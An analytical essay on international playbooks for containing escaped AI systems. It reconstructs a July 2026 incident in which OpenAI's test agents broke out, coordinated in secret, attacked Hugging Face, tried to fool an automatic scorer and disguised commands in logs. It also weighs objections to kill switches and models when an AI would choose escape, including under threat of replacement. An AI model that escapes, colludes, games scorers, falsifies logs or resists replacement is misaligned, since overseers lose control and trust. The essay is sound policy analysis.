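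Passing a few drills is weak evidence that agents will reliably obey the order. A team of agents that ignored it one time in ten would pass all of 30 drills about 4% of the time. An organization would need about 300 drills without a failure to show with similar confidence that failures happen less than once in a hundred. Agents might also behave differently when they can tell they're in a drill. And the method works only while the operator can reach the agents, so it can't test what happens after a copy has escaped.

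States could use the same idea to test the rest of a playbook. They could place a harmless marked file on rented machines in four countries, send its fingerprint to the duty officers without warning, and time how long the cloud providers take to find the file and suspend the accounts. This would measure each country's response time in hours, which a tabletop exercise cannot do.

### What happened in July 2026

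OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The tests used tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents escaped the tests through flaws in software that OpenAI hosted, and they got into Hugging Face with the help of login credentials that people had left exposed online.

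OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents unsolvable tasks. In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI calculated that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had ever solved. Hugging Face at first believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers (passage reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). METR later concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If a playbook had required officials to establish a motive before acting, they would have been working from a theory that investigators revised weeks later.

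The incident would not at any point have met the trigger in the Irish example, which requires unauthorized copies of a model in at least two member states. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and operated other people's machines from there, and OpenAI does not report that a copy of the model left the company. The broader trigger that Gomez and colleagues described, a developer's loss of control over its model, is a more useful test.

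| Date | What was known, and by whom | Would loss of control have fired as a trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a hacking test | On suspicion |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that an intruder had taken administrator control of an internal service that the agents used | Yes, inside the company |
| 8–12 July | The agents were on the internet, and from 11 July inside Hugging Face, but the published accounts do not show that either company understood this | No |
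| 13 July | Hugging Face cut off the intruder | No, since nobody had identified a developer |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in, but did not know which model it used | On suspicion, with no developer to call |
| 19 July | OpenAI saw new suspicious activity in its own network | Yes, inside the company |
| 20 July | Both companies learned that the agents were OpenAI's | Yes |

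### The chances before the break-in

On 27 June OpenAI could have stopped the test without anyone's permission, but its on-call staff advised that this was unnecessary. Stopping would have meant losing one test run, so even a slight suspicion of serious harm would have justified it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the episode among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

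OpenAI has since changed the rule and now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 27 June the staff had already found that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has published a check of that claim, and the June alert shows that a warning helps only if the people who receive it have to act on it.

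A pause in June might not have prevented the break-in, though, because the agents that carried it out belonged to tests that began later. OpenAI had a better chance to prevent it on 5 July, when it took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and fixed the problems it had found. But it resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight on 8 July.

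OpenAI contained the problem, then lifted the containment measures before anyone had verified that the cause was gone. Its engineers had repaired one route out, but the agents still tended to look for routes. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to one another, although an internal team had noticed such messages in late May. A playbook rule for ending containment could have helped, perhaps by requiring someone outside the repair team to explain why the agents had broken in, and then a small, closely watched trial run, before the full tests restarted.

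No government could have insisted on that, because officials probably did not know about what was still an internal problem.

### The break-in and the week without an owner

The attack moved fast enough that a government might not have responded in time. OpenAI calculated that the agents took under 13 hours, on a weekend, to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By the rough estimates given earlier, a regulator takes hours to days to respond.

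Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. These steps would have worked equally well against a criminal or a foreign spy, as would the measures that RAND's players chose when they did not know who the attacker was. The company also improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen on 11 July. An order to carriers would have added little. The agents used ordinary public web services, so blocking their addresses would have cut off many other people.

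For the next week nobody knew whose agents they were. Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public about the break-in, but on 20 July Axios still could not name the developer in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face had been in touch since 17 July, when OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials that it had found in its own investigation. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). Hugging Face also reported finding the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

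This is where an international playbook would have helped most. Suppose that on 16 July Hugging Face had sent every large laboratory the technical traces of the attack, asked whether the activity was theirs, and set a deadline for answering. OpenAI would have had to search its own records and might have found the match three or four days sooner. Hugging Face was already safe by then, but on 19 July agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. An earlier match would probably have led OpenAI to stop the tests before then.

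The delay would matter far more after an attack on a power grid. RAND's players also had to wait a week to learn who was responsible, and some of the options they discussed in the meantime amounted to preparing for war.

Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing the attack with commercial AI models, because the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. A playbook could address this by having providers approve emergency responders in advance. Officials should also hesitate before ordering open-weight models offline as a precaution, since victims may be using them to respond to the attack.

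### How long it took to stop

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the hacking tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents gained control of a machine and read many stored passwords and keys. A pause 30 minutes after the alert would have prevented most of this, but staff had not yet connected the alert to the tests, so they would have had to pause everything that used the affected service.

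By 20 July OpenAI had blocked the test completely, and it announced its responsibility the next day. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models that had driven most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI thus took nine days after blocking the test to stop every version on its own computers. The urgency had passed by then, so this figure may overstate how long an emergency shutdown would take. But a government that ordered a shutdown on 20 July and accepted the company's 23 July report would have relied on a wrong assurance for six days. A playbook should require developers to keep a list of where each version of a model is running, and stand-down drills should check the list.

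The first public account was also incomplete. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, so a warning sent to other governments on 20 July would have needed at least one correction.

### What the reviews could not examine

METR and Redwood's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response, so the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, which matter most for a playbook, are known only from OpenAI's account. METR wrote that it had kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. It has also called for independent investigations into the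 root causes of such incidents, which could take weeks or months, and for narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

The investigators found that in about 7% of the records they checked, agents had made the log show one command while running another. These were small tests, and METR could not rule out others that were harder to spot. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. METR and OpenAI may mean different logs, but officials relying on a developer's logs to decide on a shutdown would need to know which ones they were reading.

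The United Nations' scientific panel on AI drew a similar lesson in a September 2026 brief. According to Common Dreams, the panel found simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Adding a safeguard to only one of these layers would not have been enough, and a playbook that relies on one alarm would not be enough either.

### How far July resembles a larger emergency

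Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. His February report had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. One of METR's investigators called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

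The incident gives good reason to worry about coordination among agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their task. A monitor that judged each agent separately might have detected hundreds of minor oddities but missed that they were part of one large operation.

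The incident is weaker evidence about a rogue AI that resists shutdown. The agents depended on OpenAI's data centers throughout, and stopping the tests ended the episode. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Their victim was also unusually well prepared, with its own AI tools for spotting intruders. A less prepared target, such as a water utility, might have noticed the intrusion much later.

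The July incident did not test most of the international parts of a playbook. Nobody had to trace copies through rented machines in several countries, get a foreign company to act on another state's order, or decide whether to segment a network. RAND or a group of governments could test those parts by replaying the incident as if the agents had copied the model's weights to a foreign cloud provider on 12 July. The players would get the same alerts at the same hours, and the copies would have had eight days to spread by the time OpenAI recognized the agents as its own on 20 July.

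## Objections to having such playbooks at all

Rehearsals can improve a playbook, but some critics doubt that any version would be worth having. They argue that a playbook would not work, that governments would refuse to sign it, or that it would do more harm than good.

### There is no single switch

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fox News in November 2026 that there would be no "single kill switch that can fix all our problems". According to NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will Help*, she pointed out that an AI system can run on computers outside US jurisdiction, or with nobody in charge of it. She expects emergency shutdowns to help only to some extent.

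Feldgoise and colleagues, who work at the same center as Toner, partly answer her objection. Officials don't need one switch if they have many and can match them to the incident. This doesn't answer her point about jurisdiction, because a single state outside the agreement could host copies indefinitely and keep reinfecting everyone else.

Whether one outside state can defeat an agreement depends on how quickly the members find new copies arriving from it. Let R be the average number of further copies that each copy makes inside the member states before someone shuts it down. If R is below 1, each arrival leads on average to 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) copies, which is two at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9. If R is 1 or above, the copies keep multiplying, and the members' earlier cleanup achieves little.

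If copies double every three hours, as in the earlier example, members would have to stop each new copy within about four hours on average to keep R below 1. OpenAI took five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping tests on its own computers. Cloud providers that scan automatically for a known file might act within four hours, but probably not if the copies altered themselves. Cloud providers could not search household devices at all.

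Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, thinks shutdowns will work only for a limited time. In an interview reported in Zee News' *Before a swarm hacks the internet*, he said a kill switch would probably work on many of today's AI systems, though it would take "quite a lot of switches". He considered shutdown feasible while a system stays in one physical location, but warned that very soon a swarm might already have spread across the internet.

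Critics quoted by Arab48 make the more damaging point that some attacks by AI agents were discovered only after months, when the intrusions were largely over. A playbook cannot contain an attack before someone detects it.

The objection refutes any claim that a playbook would guarantee containment, but it is much weaker against a playbook for systems that have just escaped or that need a data center to run. Vermeer reached a similar conclusion about global shutdowns and saw it as a reason for states to coordinate smaller measures.

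### Governments may refuse to bind themselves

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. China wants the UN to lead on AI governance, but its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, which is hard to reconcile with any agreement to slow AI development.

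Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, but its government has rejected even a domestic shutdown power. In early September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed one as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, calling it a last resort and a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A similar proposal by a Labour MP, published by the campaign group ControlAI as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have allowed regulations letting a minister direct the shutdown of data centers, or of AI systems in them, in "an AI security or operational emergency".

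On 11 September the Cabinet Office refused. Its statement, reproduced in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (2026), gave these reasons:

- Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and blocking access to models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.
- Companies are responsible for developing safe products and paying for the security they need.
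- The AI Security Institute is already helping the government to understand and prepare for new risks.
- The bill will strengthen the cybersecurity of essential services, including data centers, without such a power.

The first reason repeats the objection about outside states, but it treats two different powers as one. Blocking British users' access to a foreign model would leave the model running, but shutting down a copy in a British data center, the power that Sobel's amendment described, would stop that copy. The government has a better point about scale, since many of the data centers that run advanced models are in the United States. But if every government reasoned this way, an escaped copy would be safe wherever it went, so the argument favors an international agreement.

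Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told reporters that it was better to have shutdown switches than not, but he urged British politicians to focus on persuading Washington to adopt rules that would slow AI development. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the same doubt about what a switch in one country could achieve.

The refusal matters abroad because a government that cannot order a data center to shut down for its own purposes cannot promise to do so for Ireland or Canada. Ministers have since moved toward inspection and information instead of shutdowns. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a clause tabled in October would give them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. That seems inconsistent with a refusal based on the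 limits of Britain's reach.

The government also proposed to restrict information sharing abroad. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* lists the permitted partners as the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the Irish example, Britain could pass details to Ireland and Canada but not to Brazil or Japan.

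Supporters of a playbook can reply that containment requires less of governments than a slowdown does. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), a record of a January House of Lords debate, one speaker opposed a one-sided moratorium because it would constrain Britain while its enemies carried on. The speaker wanted heavy investment in kill switches and said that if Britain found one that worked, it should "offer that to the world". A country that slows down alone may lose ground to its rivals, but being able to stop an escaped model benefits a country whatever its rivals do, and benefits it more if they can do it too.

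Rivals have accepted narrow duties of this kind before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the convention on early warning of nuclear accidents, one of the models for Truby's plan. According to NDTV, Geoffrey Hinton expects an AI equivalent of Chernobyl in 2026 or 2027. He describes a temporary blackout of financial or power systems from which people could recover, and thinks it might make them pay attention.

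President Trump has accepted the principle of a shutdown mechanism, but in April he did not explain how it would work or who would control it (Arora, 2026, *Donald Trump flags AI risks, says a ‘kill switch’ should exist*).

On present evidence, the objection is probably right about a treaty under which the United States and China would carry out each other's shutdown orders. It is much less convincing against warnings, shared file fingerprints, or an agreement among a few willing states to suspend matching accounts. But starting small leaves more states outside, which strengthens the first objection.

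### The incidents were engineering failures

Some people who run business software share Yann LeCun's view that this year's incidents were mainly engineering failures. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, a data executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two of them. In one, Anthropic's models reached live systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet. In the other, more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared in May in RubyGems, a public code library, and researchers later attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents.

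The executive instead recommends that organizations know exactly which credentials and network paths each agent can use, and be able to revoke any one of them without disrupting anything else. The EU's AI Act already takes this approach, requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to assess risks continuously, protect their systems and report serious incidents.

This is a persuasive account of prevention, but a playbook is for what happens after prevention fails. Someone still has to find and remove the 2,000 malicious packages and warn the people who installed them. Making the recommended inventory of credentials would also be one of developers' first steps under a playbook.

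Toner gives a reason to expect more such failures. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), she explained that companies deliberately design agents to be persistent, so an agent that meets an obstacle may try "creative and undesirable workarounds". She added that there is no settled science for building advanced systems that reliably do what people want. If she is right, careful engineering will reduce the number of escapes but not end them. LeCun could answer that in July nobody had trouble switching off the agents once OpenAI knew they were its own. That is a good argument against using the July incident to justify plans for power cuts, but not against plans to find the owner of an unidentified agent sooner.

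Another version of the objection is that governments should spend their limited money and attention elsewhere, and some would put prevention first. In a commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, a former British defence secretary compares the threat from superintelligent AI to nuclear war and argues for banning the technology. From this position, planning to contain such a system concedes too much, because it means accepting that companies will build one.

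Others would invest in infrastructure that can withstand an attack. Gruetzemacher considers this the more tractable way to reduce the risk, since it requires neither a slowdown nor a solution to the problem of aligning AI with human values. He distinguishes two kinds of resilience:

- **Against the AI.** Robots might stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their authorization. Power plants might keep a physical shutdown that no software could bypass, with two people needed to restart them.
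- **Against the containment measures.** Countries might prepare food supplies, medicines and backup power so that they could survive a network or electricity shutdown. He notes that research on feeding people after a catastrophe exists but that no state has acted on it.

Preparing for shutdowns makes a playbook easier to use, while protecting infrastructure from the AI makes drastic measures harder to justify. In the earlier example, officials needed to be at least 10% sure of the threat before segmenting a country's networks. If letting hospitals and payment systems work offline halved the harm from segmentation, the threshold would fall to 5%. If stronger defenses instead halved the damage the AI could do, the threshold would rise to 20%.

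Resilience is probably the better use of a large budget, because backup power also helps in a storm and stronger defenses also stop ordinary criminals. Building it will take years, though, and Gruetzemacher is unsure which organization could manage the work. He also thinks that many of the measures would have limited effect unless countries adopted them worldwide. Defenses can also fail, as when the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian centrifuges whose control systems were not connected to the internet. The cheapest parts of a playbook, such as a list of duty officers and a legal shield for companies that obey a valid order, would take little money away from resilience.

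### A plan could make matters worse

A containment plan might reassure people who ought to stay worried. Toner described AI companies as locked in a race and asked whether the public can trust them to weigh risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck". A company under that pressure could cite the playbook to justify releasing a model it would otherwise have held back, and legislators could cite it to justify regulating less.

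A playbook could increase total harm if the reassurance it provides makes escapes more frequent. If it reduces the average harm from an escape by a share h, total harm rises when the frequency of escapes increases by more than h / (1 − h). This break-even increase is about 43% for a plan that prevents 30% of the harm, but only 11% for one that prevents 10%. A weak plan that people trust could therefore easily do more harm than having none. Governments could guard against this by publishing the results of drills, including the failures, and by refusing to count the playbook as a safeguard when a developer argues that a model is safe to release.

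Another objection is that attackers could seize the shutdown power. A close precedent is the systems American telephone companies keep for carrying out court-ordered surveillance. In 2024, US officials confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several carriers and copied some of the information they held for such requests. A tool that let officials disconnect machines remotely would attract the same kind of attacker, and perhaps a rogue AI as well.

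Drafters can avoid most of this danger by not building a central tool. In the playbook described so far, officials send a signed order, and engineers in each company carry it out with equipment they already use. An attacker would have to forge the order and get it past the people who check it. This process is slower than a remote switch, and a government worried mainly about speed might choose the switch.

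A ready plan might also tempt officials to act too early, since a minister who had a shutdown procedure and did not use it would be easy to blame afterward. But people without a plan feel the same pressure. RAND's players had no playbook, and some still discussed electromagnetic pulse weapons. A cautious official could at least cite written thresholds to justify waiting.

Finally, the prospect of shutdown might change how a capable AI system behaves, for better or worse. According to Fox News' *AI 'kill switch' will make humanity less safe, could spawn 'hostile' superintelligence*, Lars Buttler and Rob Meadows, executives at the company AI Foundation, argued in 2023 that kill switches could make a superintelligence more likely to be hostile to humanity. Their argument was speculative because no superintelligence existed.

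Gruetzemacher argues that if infrastructure is resilient and containment is credible, a system considering taking control faces more uncertainty and may decide not to try. He limits the argument to adversarial systems and says the threat must be believable, which it may not be if the measures would hurt people so badly that leaders would never order them. The argument is part of his case for preparing countries to survive a shutdown.

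Both claims fit a simple model of a system that weighs its options. Let s be its chance of escaping successfully, G what it would gain by escaping, and K what it expects to keep by staying under control. It gains nothing if it tries and fails. Escape is then the better choice when

s × G > K.

The table uses invented values, with G set at 100.

| Situation | s | s × G | K | Better choice for the system |
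|---|---|---|---|---|
| No playbook | 10% | 10 | 5 | Escape |
| Credible playbook | 2% | 2 | 5 | Stay |
| Credible playbook, but the system expects its developer to replace it soon | 2% | 2 | 1 | Escape |

Gruetzemacher's deterrence works by lowering s. Buttler and Meadows' warning makes sense if a kill switch mainly lowers K, by convincing the system that it has little to lose. Gruetzemacher concedes that a system aware of its coming replacement might take significant risks, which is the case in the last row of the table. Drafters have some influence over K, because a plan to shut down every copy of a model, even those that still follow instructions, gives the compliant copies less reason to cooperate.

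Nobody has tested whether the risk of containment would deter a real system. The agents in July seem to have cared about an automatic scorer, and the published investigations do not describe them weighing that risk. Deterrence also requires the system to know about the plan, which would help it evade the plan. A playbook therefore has to be worth having even if it deters nothing.

### Existing institutions could adapt

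Even people who take the risk seriously may prefer to leave emergencies to existing bodies. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that existing expert regulators would regulate AI, informed by the AI Security Institute's findings (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the government has also resisted a single cyber regulator, which Lord Birt proposed because the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. The case for this approach is that regulators, police forces and network operators handle incidents every week, while the staff of a special AI emergency body might wait years for their first one and get little practice.

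The response to the Conficker worm is good evidence for the objection that international responders don't need pre-authorized playbooks. The worm appeared in late 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. Security companies, researchers and domain name registries formed a working group and blocked the domain names the worm would contact for instructions. When a new version could choose from 50,000 names a day, the group recruited registries in over a hundred countries and territories to help block them. They did this without a treaty or a pre-authorized plan.

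The same case shows the limits of improvising. The group announced itself about three months after the worm appeared, and many machines stayed infected for years. Responders would not have three months against a rogue AI that doubled every three hours. The worm also followed fixed rules that researchers could work out by reading its code.

Britain's bill shows how far one existing system has adapted. Its new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. Miller objects in *Cyber security*, an LBC opinion article, that "you can't lose oversight you never had". His company, HelmGuard, found its own agents skipping required reviews and, in one case, trying to fetch secrets from a live system. The company's defenses stopped the attempt, so it caused no incident and the clause would not have applied. When an MP asked the minister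 for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

Most advocates of a playbook would agree with much of this objection. Truby and the Chatham House paper would rely mainly on existing organizations, and a playbook could consist largely of assigning them jobs. The remaining disagreement is about legal authority, which regulators and network operators can't give themselves during an emergency, though they can adapt their staff and procedures.
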